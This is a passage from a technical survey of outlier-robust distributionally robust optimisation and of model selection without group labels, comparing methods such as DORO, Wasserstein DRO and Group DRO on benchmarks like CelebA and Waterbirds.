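min_θ E_(Z∼P_train) [ exp( sup_z {ℓ(θ; z) − h(z) − λc(z, Z)} / (λγ) ) ]

where c is the cost of moving Z to z. Each training step draws one example, searches for the nearby point that maximises the expression in braces, and takes a gradient step there. For convex losses and a concave inner problem, the error of this algorithm falls as 1/√T over T steps, down to a level set by the accuracy of the inner search. This bound covers optimisation only. It does not say how close the solution is to the best model for the clean data.

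In linear regression with 10,000 examples, unbalanced transport and Nietert and colleagues' older method both had an excess risk of 0.033, but unbalanced transport took 12 seconds and the older method took 24 minutes. With 20,000 examples, unbalanced transport took 22 seconds and the older method took more than 200 minutes. In linear classification, the outliers were inputs reversed in direction and stretched by a factor C. At C = 6, accuracy was 92% with unbalanced transport and 72% with the older method. At C = 100, accuracy was 95% with unbalanced transport and 97% with the older method.

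The method depends heavily on h. Without it, the objective is a tilted loss with a positive tilt, so an outlier with a high loss gets more weight than in ERM. Wang and colleagues found that omitting the prior knowledge can make their method perform worse than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

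### How distance separates an outlier from a minority

An example's position in a representation can help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones when the losses are the same. Suppose a network has the same loss on a correctly labelled blond man and on a dark-haired man labelled blond. If the representation captures hair colour, the first photograph lies near other blond men with the same label, while the second lies among dark-haired men with the opposite label. A method that compares each example with its neighbours can keep the first and reject the second.

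Stromberg and colleagues' nearest-neighbour relabelling uses this principle. It fails when label errors are concentrated in a minority group, because many of the neighbours are then mislabelled too. It also needs a suitable representation, since a network that has learned only "man means not blond" may place blond and dark-haired men close together.

The two outlier-robust Wasserstein methods use a cruder signal, the distance from one common centre. If 5% of the data lie 10 units from the centre, those points add 0.05 × 10² = 5 to the mean squared distance, whether they are a tight cluster of real people or scattered errors.

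Nietert and colleagues' refined version limits the variance in every direction, which can make a tightly clustered minority look even more like outliers. The minority adds all 5 units of variance in one direction, while errors spread evenly over ten directions add only 0.5 in each.

Under Wang and colleagues' classification settings, a distant minority could lose most of its weight. They set λ = 10 and γ = 2 and used the squared distance from the estimated mean as h. For large λ, an example's weight is roughly proportional to exp((ℓ − h)/20). An example at the centre of a minority 6 units from the mean then has about a sixth of the weight of a majority example at the mean with the same loss, since exp(−36/20) ≈ 0.17. Its loss would have to be 36 higher to offset this. Neither paper includes a test with a minority group.

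Wrong labels on ordinary inputs present the opposite problem, because those inputs are not far from the rest of the data. In Wang and colleagues' classification data, setting C = 1 would be equivalent to flipping labels, apart from a small shift, because the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. The smallest C they used there was 6, so these experiments test distant inputs and not the kind of label errors found in CelebA or Waterbirds.

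### Contaminated training data with a provable algorithm

Li and colleagues model outliers and distribution shift separately. An adversary replaces a share ε of the training examples, and the deployment distribution may lie anywhere within a Wasserstein-1 distance r of the clean one. They propose checking that any such method reduces to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift and to DRO when there are no outliers.

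The algorithm covers linear models with convex losses of bounded slope. The formula above rewrites the worst-case loss as an average loss plus a penalty on w, so the algorithm has to minimise this sum despite the outliers. Each step needs a weighted average of the training inputs. A single extreme input could badly distort an ordinary average, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean. Such estimators identify directions in which the data vary too much, and remove or down-weight examples that lie far out in those directions.

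If the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the worst-case risk comes within order

σζ‖w*‖√ε

of the best possible, where w* is the optimal weight vector. The dimension does not appear in this bound, unlike in Nietert and colleagues' general result. It does affect the amount of data needed, which is of order d log d / ε. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 700,000 examples before constants. The running time is polynomial, which nobody has proved for DORO.

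However, the theorem does not solve the worst-group problem, because it protects against small movements of the inputs and its penalty does not distinguish between groups. Li and colleagues chose this setting partly because CVaR and related divergences amplify outliers. Their main results are theorems, without experiments on real data.

### Contamination at deployment

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* assumes clean training data and a deployment distribution of the form (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is arbitrary. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst R makes the risk infinite for every model. The paper therefore restricts R to a "bulk" region B that contains most of the clean data. The objective is

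(1 − ε) E_(P_B)[ℓ] + ε sup_(z∈B) ℓ(θ; z)

where P_B is an estimate of the clean distribution restricted to B.

The method finds B by fitting a score on part of the data, usually a distance from the mean that accounts for the data's covariance, and then choosing a cut-off using m separate examples. With confidence 1 − δ, B holds at least a chosen share 1 − κ of the clean distribution, provided κ is at least √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For m = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the highest share the method can certify is 95.7%. A further theorem bounds the risk at deployment, but the bound depends on the true contamination level and other quantities that cannot be determined from training data. Users have to choose ε by validation.

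For common losses and linear models, the supremum has a closed form and the objective becomes a small convex program. In a test on California house prices, models trained on the eastern half of the state predicted prices in the western fifth. This method's mean absolute error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and $127,000 for ERM.

The CivilComments experiment adds the same contamination term to Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.6% with a linear classifier on fixed text features. Group DRO trained on the same bulk region reached only 45.3%, so filtering the data does not explain the gain. These figures are well below the 64.6% that Zhai and colleagues' ERM model reached with BERT.

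Wrong training labels could harm this method. The filter for CivilComments does not use labels, so mislabelled comments can stay in the bulk. The training algorithm approximates the supremum with a smooth maximum over each batch, which gives extra weight to the comments with the highest losses.

### Bayesian DRO with a DORO-like filter

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, replace the uncertainty set with a probability distribution over possible data distributions. They start from a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian model for an unknown distribution, and update it with the training data. The objective averages φ(R_Q(θ)) over distributions Q drawn from the result, where

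φ(u) = b exp(u/b) − b

Because φ is convex, distributions with a high risk count more, especially if b is small.

Outliers also get more weight, so Bariletto and colleagues filter out a share ε of the examples at each gradient step, as DORO does. They tested this on simulated linear regression with 90 features, 100 examples and 5% outliers. Without the filter, test error became unstable and higher than that of ordinary least squares. Filtering brought it below that of least squares, and they confirmed the improvement in 200 repeated simulations.

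The accompanying theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that b grows with the sample size. It shows that the method finds the best model for the clean data if the trimmed average loss converges to the clean risk for every θ. This condition is demanding because outliers can have low losses under some models, and trimming then removes clean examples. As b grows, φ approaches a straight line and the objective approaches an average with no extra caution. The method therefore guards mainly against the uncertainty of a small sample, whereas subpopulation shift remains however large the sample is.

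### Which methods work on deep networks

| Method | Contamination it addresses | Distributions it considers | Guarantee | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORO | Training | CVaR or χ² set after the most favourable removal | Worst-group bound, weak for small groups; none for the algorithm | ResNet18 and BERT-base (Zhai and colleagues); ResNet50 (Han and colleagues) |
| Iterative trimming | Training | None; can precede DRO | Recovers generalised linear models | Deep image classifiers and generators |
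| Two-level tilted loss | Training | Reweighted groups, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty | No worst-group bound under contamination | Logistic regression; convolutional networks with one tilt |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Training, though Li and colleagues dispute this | Wasserstein ball after removing a share ε, with limited spread | Average clean risk within order r + √(dε) | Linear models |
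| Unbalanced transport | Training | Reweighted and moved data, with a penalty h | Convergence for convex losses | Linear models, 20,000 examples |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | Training, followed by a shift | Wasserstein-1 ball around the clean distribution | Worst-case risk within order √ε | None in the main paper |
| Bulk-calibrated sets | Deployment | Clean data plus a share ε from the bulk | Risk bound with unobservable terms | Linear classifier on CivilComments |
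| Bayesian DRO with a filter | Training | Posterior over distributions after trimming | Consistent if trimmed ERM is | Linear regression, 100 examples |

Among these methods, only DORO, iterative trimming and single-level tilting have results on deep networks. A related approach combines a divergence, which accounts for sampling error, with the Prokhorov distance, which lets a small share of the data move arbitrarily far. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) apply it to neural networks in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, but it too targets general corruption rather than small subgroups.

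These methods face different obstacles on larger models. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs a linear model, and Nietert and colleagues' convex program needs a loss with a special form. Unbalanced transport would be easier to try on a deep network because it uses ordinary stochastic gradients, but its convergence theorem would no longer apply. Choosing h is the harder problem, since a photograph's distance from the average in raw pixels is a poor guide to whether its label is wrong.

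## Choosing a trained model with and without group labels

DORO trains without group labels, but its worst-group accuracy of 72.2% on CelebA depends on oracle selection, which uses those labels to choose the checkpoint. Zhai and colleagues also tried three selection rules that need no group labels: highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR and lowest CVaR-DORO risk. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for each rule, with α = 0.2 and, for DORO, ε = 0.005.

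| Training method | Oracle | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

Under oracle selection, which uses group labels to pick the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, CVaR-DORO leads ERM by 18 points in worst-group accuracy. The lead disappears when checkpoints are selected by average accuracy instead, which lowers worst-group accuracy by 27 points for CVaR-DORO and by more than 40 for each χ² method. The best and worst training methods differ by only 22 points under oracle selection, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more here than the training objective.

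Selecting models by CVaR or CVaR-DORO risk did not help ERM or CVaR-DORO. Zhai and colleagues report that these rules work better than selecting by average accuracy for the χ² methods, but the gains are at most 8 points and some confidence intervals are as wide as ±12.

Even the 45.4% for CVaR-DORO depends partly on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose α and ε. A user who also had to choose these without group labels might get a worse result.

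### Why a low upper bound can mislead

The model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group risk. CVaR is an upper bound on the risk of every large enough group, but the bound can be tight for one model and loose for another.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of 1,000 validation examples, and α = 0.1. Model A has a loss of 1.5 on 100 examples spread evenly across the data and 0.1 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 1.0 on all 100 minority examples and 0.1 on the rest.

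| | CVaR | Mean loss | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |

Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or the lowest mean loss selects B, even though its worst-group risk is four times as high. Group labels are needed to see that B's high losses all fall in one group.

Using accuracy instead of loss does not solve the problem. Zhai and colleagues infer from Hu and colleagues' theorem that no rule without group labels can beat average accuracy for every possible definition of the groups. A better rule therefore has to assume something about the groups.

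### What "no group labels" covers

Many methods that train without group labels still need them for tuning, and some also use them to refit part of the network. The results table in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists these uses separately for each method, which makes the methods easier to compare. Oracle selection remains common, for instance in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

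In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing group labels by tuning the same methods twice, once by worst-class accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains a network with extra weight on examples that a first network misclassified.

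| Method | GRACE, no group labels | GRACE, all group labels | MIMIC-IV, no group labels | MIMIC-IV, all group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| CVaR | 88.7 | 88.9 | 38.3 | 76.2 |
| JTT | 67.2 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| AFR | 52.7 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

None of these methods uses group labels in training, but three of them lose more than 20 points on one of the datasets when tuned without them. ERM is unaffected. It is therefore fair to describe CVaR, JTT or AFR as using no group labels in training only if the number used for tuning is also given. The same applies to DORO.

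Labels for only some of the groups are not a safe substitute for labels for all of them. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, unless ERM is already optimal for the known groups, there is an omitted group on which some Group DRO solution has a higher risk than ERM. Their experiments with one known attribute gave inconsistent results. On MIMIC-IV, knowing only race was enough to bring CVaR to 76.3%. On GRACE, tuning CVaR by age groups gave 47.5%, far below the 88.7% it reached without any group labels.

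### Selection against a learned worst case

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that a generative model can learn what a badly served group looks like. They train such a model, the adversary, alongside the classifier, and it shifts probability towards examples with high losses. Their Minmax rule then works as follows:

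1. Save the classifier θ and the adversary ψ at regular intervals.
2. Compute the reweighted validation loss of every saved classifier under every saved adversary, (1/n) Σ_i [q_ψ(x_i, y_i)/q_0(x_i, y_i)] ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i), where q_0 is the generative model fitted to the ordinary training data.
3. Discard adversaries whose estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data exceeds log 10.
4. Choose the classifier whose highest remaining loss is lowest.

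Greedy-Minmax saves memory by keeping only the best classifier so far and the adversaries' weights on the validation examples. Michel and colleagues compare two training runs by testing both classifiers against the adversaries from both runs.

They tested the rules on film reviews, after adding the word "so" to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The table gives worst-group validation accuracy, averaged over five runs.

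| Rule | Choosing when to stop | Choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Minmax without the divergence limit | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Minmax | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Greedy-Minmax | 32.2 | not tested |
| Oracle | 51.0 | 38.3 |

Minmax is clearly better than average accuracy for stopping and recovers about 60% of the oracle's score. The differences in the last column are small compared with the standard deviations of 11 to 13 points. The oracle also has an advantage in this test because it chooses by the validation accuracy that the table reports.

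The divergence limit of log 10 suits larger groups than the ones in this experiment. A group that makes up a share p of the data has a divergence of log(1/p), so the limit corresponds to a group of 10%, but positive reviews with "so" make up only about 2.5% of the data. The limit still improved the results, probably by removing unrealistic adversaries.

Michel and colleagues compared model selection with and without group labels on two collections of tweets. On the collection of 100,000 tweets, selecting with group labels raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1%. Replacing ERM with adversarial training, while still selecting without group labels, raised it only to 30.3%. On the collection of 25,000 tweets, however, selecting with group labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of adversarial training from 69.1% to 63.1%. Noise in small validation groups could explain this, since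 the data contain 12 groups and some are very rare.

A DORO user would have to train the adversary separately. The adversary also has to assign a likelihood to each example, which is easy for language models but not for many image generators.

### Worst-class accuracy

A much simpler rule is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with 13 other rules for choosing when to stop without group labels, using many training methods on 12 datasets. The table shows how many points lower the worst-group accuracy of each rule's chosen checkpoint was than that of the best checkpoint.

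| Rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 12.5 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Highest average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

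Worst-class accuracy had the smallest mean loss of all 14 rules relative to the best checkpoint. This comparison is strict because Yang and colleagues identify the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set. Selection with a labelled validation set would also fall short of it.

The rule works when the failing group lowers the accuracy of its whole class, or when the main problem is that one class is rare. It can still miss a small group. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. At that proportion, a model that is right on 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men has a class accuracy of 91.9%, while a model that is right on 91% of blond women and 80% of blond men has a class accuracy of 90.4%. If "blond" were the worst class for both models, the rule would select the first.

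Some individual methods lose more than the averages suggest. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 70.0% when Yang and colleagues selected the model by worst-group accuracy on the test set, but 48.3% when they selected it by worst-class accuracy on the validation set. CVaR's fell from 64.1% to 60.2%. On MultiNLI, Gourabathina and colleagues report 63.0% for CVaR with validation group labels and 48.2% without them. Neither comparison includes DORO, so they do not show whether selecting by worst-class accuracy would improve its results.

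Methods that stay close to an ERM network may be easier to tune without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, which freezes the network and adds a small correction to its class scores. When the model was chosen by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy, MARLA lost at most 2.2 points on any of seven datasets.

### Groups inferred on the validation set

Another approach guesses the missing group labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) starts from a classifier that relies heavily on the spurious attribute. It divides the validation set by true label and by the biased classifier's prediction, which gives K² cells for K classes. It then scores each candidate model by its mean accuracy over the cells or by its lowest accuracy in any cell. The lowest-accuracy score worked better with few classes.

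On CelebA, this gives four cells. If the biased classifier separated men from women, blond people predicted as "not blond" would mostly be men. An ordinary ERM network is a poor choice of biased classifier, because few of the photographs it misclassifies show blond men. Its error cells would mostly contain photographs that are mislabelled or difficult for other reasons.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes EVaLS, which splits the validation data at random into two parts. It uses one part to retrain the network's last layer on examples chosen by their loss. It divides the other into inferred environments and selects the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

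Without group labels, Gourabathina and colleagues obtained 38.9% on CivilComments and 43.0% on GRACE with EVaLS, compared with 63.2% and 93.3% with ERM. They say they tuned by worst-class accuracy in this setting, so these results may not reflect EVaLS's own selection rule.

SELF, another last-layer method, also did badly in their tests, with 43.6% on CelebA. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), which introduced SELF, reports that the method nearly matches retraining on group-balanced data while using no group labels and less than 3% of the held-out class labels. These differing results are a reason to test such methods on one's own data before relying on them.

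### Refitting the last layer before choosing

A user with group labels on the validation set can refit part of each model before choosing between them. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) freeze each saved network, fit a new last layer to group-balanced validation data, and then compare worst-group accuracies. They call this repair-aware selection. Ranking the networks before refitting could discard one that has learned useful features but whose original last layer relies on the wrong ones.

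The repair removed most of the difference in worst-group accuracy between four versions of the training method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the repair and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it. On CivilComments, the gap between the best and worst versions shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3.

The choice of checkpoint may matter a little more. On CelebA, repairing a single checkpoint gave 86.9%, while choosing among several repaired checkpoints gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on the pool. The gain amounts to four or five of the 180 test photographs of blond men.

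Refitting the last layer works better with data that the network has not trained on. With the same Waterbirds network, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% when the last layer was fitted to group-balanced training data and 92.5% when it was fitted to validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

Wang and colleagues fit the final last layers on the whole labelled validation set and then rank them on the same data, which can favour a layer that has overfitted. Holding out some labelled examples for the ranking is safer.

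### How many labelled examples are enough

Suppose two models are right on 85% and 90% of the smallest group. If d is the share of the group on which exactly one of them is right, the difference measured on n examples has a variance of (d − 0.05²)/n. With independent errors, d = 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.22. To pick the better model with 95% probability, the gap of 0.05 has to be 1.645 standard errors, which gives

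n = 1.645² × (0.22 − 0.0025) / 0.05² ≈ 235

A statistical test that detects the gap 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level requires more examples, about 680, because 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 replaces 1.645 in the calculation. Comparing models that make similar mistakes takes fewer examples, because d is smaller.

| Accuracies | Share on which exactly one is right | Better model picked, 90% of the time | Better model picked, 95% of the time | Significant difference, 80% of the time |
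|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 90% | 22% (independent errors) | 140 | 240 | 680 |
| 85% and 90% | 10% | 60 | 110 | 310 |
| 65% and 70% | 44% (independent errors) | 290 | 470 | 1,370 |
| 65% and 70% | 20% | 130 | 210 | 620 |

These numbers include only members of the smallest group. If each group has the same share as in training, CelebA's validation set of 19,867 images contains about 170 blond men. That is enough to pick the better of the first two models about 92% of the time. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues also used, the smallest group would have about 67 validation examples, which lowers the probability to 81%.

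Chance has more influence on selection when many checkpoints are compared. If 30 models each had a true accuracy of 85% and their measured accuracies on 170 examples were independent, the highest would be about 90.6% on average. Real checkpoints share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the selected checkpoint's validation accuracy still tends to exceed its true accuracy.

### A procedure for three cases

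If the whole validation set has group labels, the following steps use them for both repair and selection:

1. Split each group at random into two halves, one for fitting last layers and one for choosing. If the smallest group has fewer than about 200 examples, use five-fold cross-validation instead.
2. Save the network after every epoch, and fit a group-balanced last layer to each saved network. Keep the original versions as candidates too.
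3. Rank the candidates by worst-group accuracy on the examples kept for choosing. With many groups, average the three lowest group accuracies. This rule gave better results on all but one of the datasets in *Stylized Meta-Album*.
4. Treat candidates within one standard error of the best as tied, and take the one with the highest average accuracy.
5. Put an ERM network through the same steps.

Random sampling is wasteful when only a few hundred examples can be given group labels. A random sample of 300 CelebA photographs would include about three of blond men. Since hair colour is already labelled, an annotator could look only at photographs of blond people, but 300 of those would include about 17 men, which is still too few.

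A more efficient method is to shortlist two models by worst-class accuracy and collect group labels only for the examples that exactly one of them gets right, since the other examples don't affect the difference between the models. CelebA's validation set has roughly 3,000 photographs of blond people. If the models differ on a tenth of them, about 300 group labels are enough to determine which model is right on more of the set's blond men. Other groups that might be the worst need the same check. This comparison gives only the difference in correct answers, so estimating either model's accuracy on a group requires a separate sample of that group.

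Group labels can also guide training, as in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, but the user should then set some aside to choose the final model.

Without any group labels, worst-class accuracy is the best-tested rule for choosing a model. ERM followed by class-balanced retraining of the last layer on held-out data is a good starting point, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining* describes it as a simple but strong baseline. DORO is harder to justify here, because its advantage over ERM on CelebA disappeared under all three label-free rules that Zhai and colleagues tried. If a user still tries it, α and ε should come from a short list fixed in advance, and the choice should not rest on CVaR or average accuracy. Inferred groups can serve as a second check. If they lead to a different model from the one chosen by worst-class accuracy, the examples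 on which the two models differ are the ones to inspect by hand.

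## Comparing the methods with Group DRO on image and text benchmarks

On CelebA, CVaR-DORO reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.2% and Group DRO reached 88.9%. Group DRO had a group label for every training image, whereas DORO used group labels only to choose settings and checkpoints. The 17-point gap does not measure the value of group labels in training, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Zhai and colleagues took the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups instead of the usual four, which can only lower the score, and they used ResNet18, a smaller network than the ResNet50 used for Group DRO.

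The ERM baselines also differ, at 53.9% in the DORO experiments and 47.8% in the Group DRO experiments. DORO improved on its baseline by 18 points and Group DRO by 41.

A fair comparison has to match:

- the test images, their labels and the definition of the groups (on Waterbirds, this includes the three mislabelled species)
- the network, its pretraining and the image size
- the group labels each method may use, and whether it uses them to train, to refit the last layer or only to select a model
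- the number of settings tried, including weight decay, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- the number of training runs

### Matched comparisons with CVaR and DORO

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison for CVaR in *Just Train Twice*, which introduced JTT. They used ResNet50 for images, BERT for text and oracle selection. For the first three datasets, they reported the Group DRO figures that Sagawa and colleagues had published. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

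| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the four datasets, CVaR closes about a fifth of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, and JTT closes about three quarters. CVaR gains most on CelebA, but its average accuracy there is 82.5%, compared with 95.6% for ERM and 92.9% for Group DRO.

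Han and colleagues' re-implementation of DORO allows a closer comparison than the original experiments because it uses the same image network and CelebA groups as the results in the table. Its CVaR-DORO scores are 14 points below Group DRO on Waterbirds and 13 below on CelebA. The CelebA gap is more than three times its standard error, so the small number of test photographs is unlikely to explain it. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO is 6 points below Group DRO, but Han and colleagues used a smaller text model. The two sets of experiments were also tuned differently, so these gaps are only estimates of what group labels add.

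CVaR also trails Group DRO with a much simpler model, by 23 points on CivilComments with the linear classifier in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*.

The ranking of methods that train without group labels is less certain. JTT led CVaR by 17 points on CelebA in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but by only 6 points in *Change is Hard*, where Yang and colleagues selected both models by worst-group test accuracy. When they selected by worst-class accuracy instead, CVaR led by 12 points.

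### Methods that infer the groups

JTT uses the errors of a first network as a substitute for group labels. That network must not fit the training set perfectly, or there would be no errors to collect. JTT fixes its list of misclassified examples once, whereas CVaR picks new high-loss examples in every batch. Mislabelled examples can end up on JTT's list and keep their extra weight throughout the second training run.

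SSA uses a small set of images with group labels to train a network to predict the attribute, such as sex in CelebA. The predicted attribute and the known class label together give each image a predicted group, which Group DRO can then use for training. PG-DRO is a variant that keeps the predicted probabilities. If the predictor gives a 70% probability that a photograph of a blond person shows a man, 70% of the photograph's weight counts towards blond men and 30% towards blond women.

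GIC looks for the spurious attribute by comparing the training set with a reference dataset. A useful reference contains the same kinds of images but a different link between attribute and label. A feature whose link to the label changes between the two datasets is a likely shortcut. GIC uses this comparison to train an attribute predictor, then runs Group DRO on the inferred groups.

XRM needs no group labels and no second dataset. It splits the training set in two and trains one network on each part. During training, it flips labels when the networks confidently predict a different class, which makes the networks rely even more on the shortcut. XRM then uses each network's mistakes on the part it did not train on to infer the minority groups for Group DRO. This procedure may fail to distinguish a mislabelled photograph from one in a neglected group, a problem DORO also faces.

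On the standard benchmarks, training with inferred groups can work almost as well as training with true ones. Jo, Kim and Chae list published results for most of these methods in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. SSA has a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, compared with 86.3% and 89.4% for GIC and 90.6% and 89.3% for Group DRO. The difference between the highest and lowest of the three CelebA scores amounts to a single test photograph.

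Their table puts SSA and GIC in the same "no group labels" category as ERM, although SSA trains its attribute predictor on group-labelled images. In *ProME*, Wang and colleagues separate methods that use validation group labels only for selection from methods that also fit something to them, and place SSA in the second category.

### Balanced subsampling and last-layer retraining

Undersampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images on CelebA, or 3.4% of the training set, and only 224 on Waterbirds. Progressive data expansion (PDE) first trains on this balanced subset, so that the network learns hair colour before the shortcut becomes useful, and then adds the remaining images a few at a time. Without a worst-case objective, PDE reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA, where its lead over Group DRO amounts to three photographs.

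Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the features of an ERM network and refits only its last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. On CelebA, this works if the network has learned to recognise both hair colour and sex but its last layer gives sex too much weight. When DFR has to reuse training images for the balanced subset, it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA.

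ProME combines last-layer retraining with a training stage that needs no group labels. After brief ERM training, it computes the average representation of each class. It scores each training example by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other class's, then splits the training set at the median score. Examples that contradict the shortcut should mostly fall into the lower-scoring half. Further training penalises any difference in loss between the halves. The higher of the two losses equals their mean plus half their difference, so reducing the difference brings the higher loss closer to the mean.

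A median split can at most double a minority's share of the data. In Waterbirds, 240 training images, or 5% of the total, contradict the shortcut, so even if all of them fell in the harder half, they would make up only 10% of it.

Wang and colleagues report that ProME reaches worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The mean of 87.0% is 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The CivilComments score is 6.5 points above the best earlier result in their comparison and almost 9 above Group DRO's score in *Just Train Twice*. However, the baseline scores come from papers with different training protocols. Much of ProME's advantage may also come from refitting the last layer on validation data, since this step removed most of the differences between versions of its training stage.

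### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but relies on the blond men in the test set resembling those in the training set. Jo, Kim and Chae removed this resemblance by moving photographs between the two sets until all the blond men in the test set wore glasses and none in the training set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, and PDE's fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

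This change alters a group's appearance, but it also makes glasses on a man a perfect predictor of non-blond hair in the training set, because no blond man there wears them. If blond men with glasses were counted as a separate group, that group would have no training examples, and Group DRO does not protect groups that are absent from training.

Such a weakness would barely lower accuracy for blond men on the standard CelebA test set, because only 16 of the 180 wear glasses. A network that was right on 60% of those 16 and 92% of the others would still be 89% accurate for the group.

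To cover shifts inside groups, Jo, Kim and Chae enlarge the uncertainty set. Their hierarchical DRO considers the distributions

𝒬 = { Σ_g q_g Q_g : W_∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ r_g for every group g }, with r_g = r/√n_g

The weights q_g can take any values that sum to one, as in Group DRO. Each group's distribution may also move from P_g to a nearby Q_g. The distance W_∞ limits how far any single example may move, whereas W_1 limits only the average movement. Small groups get a larger radius because a small sample represents its group less reliably. In CelebA, the radius for blond men is about seven times that for non-blond women.

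The method measures distance in the network's internal representation, just before the last layer, and never changes an example's label. Its objective is

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g E_{P_g} [ max { ℓ(z′, y) : ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ r_g } ]

where z(x) is the representation of image x and ℓ(z′, y) is the loss when the last layer receives z′ instead. This is an upper bound on the worst-case risk over 𝒬, because some points z′ may not correspond to any real photograph. Training adds one step to the Group DRO algorithm. After drawing an example, the algorithm moves its representation one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back to a distance of r_g if it has gone further. The usual updates of the group weight and the network then use the loss at the new point.

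For two classes and logistic loss, the inner maximum has a simple form, which Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, derive:

log(1 + exp(−(margin − r_g ‖w‖)))

where w is the weight vector of the last layer. The perturbation reduces every margin by r_g‖w‖, so the network needs larger margins on small groups. Suppose an example has a margin of 2, ‖w‖ is 3, and the radius for blond men is 0.38, the largest value that Jo, Kim and Chae tried for the smallest group. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.35 for a blond man, but only to 0.15 for a non-blond woman.

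Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment, C/√n_g, depends on group size in the same way, but it adds a constant to a group's loss and so changes only the group weights. Hierarchical DRO also changes how much each example within a group affects training.

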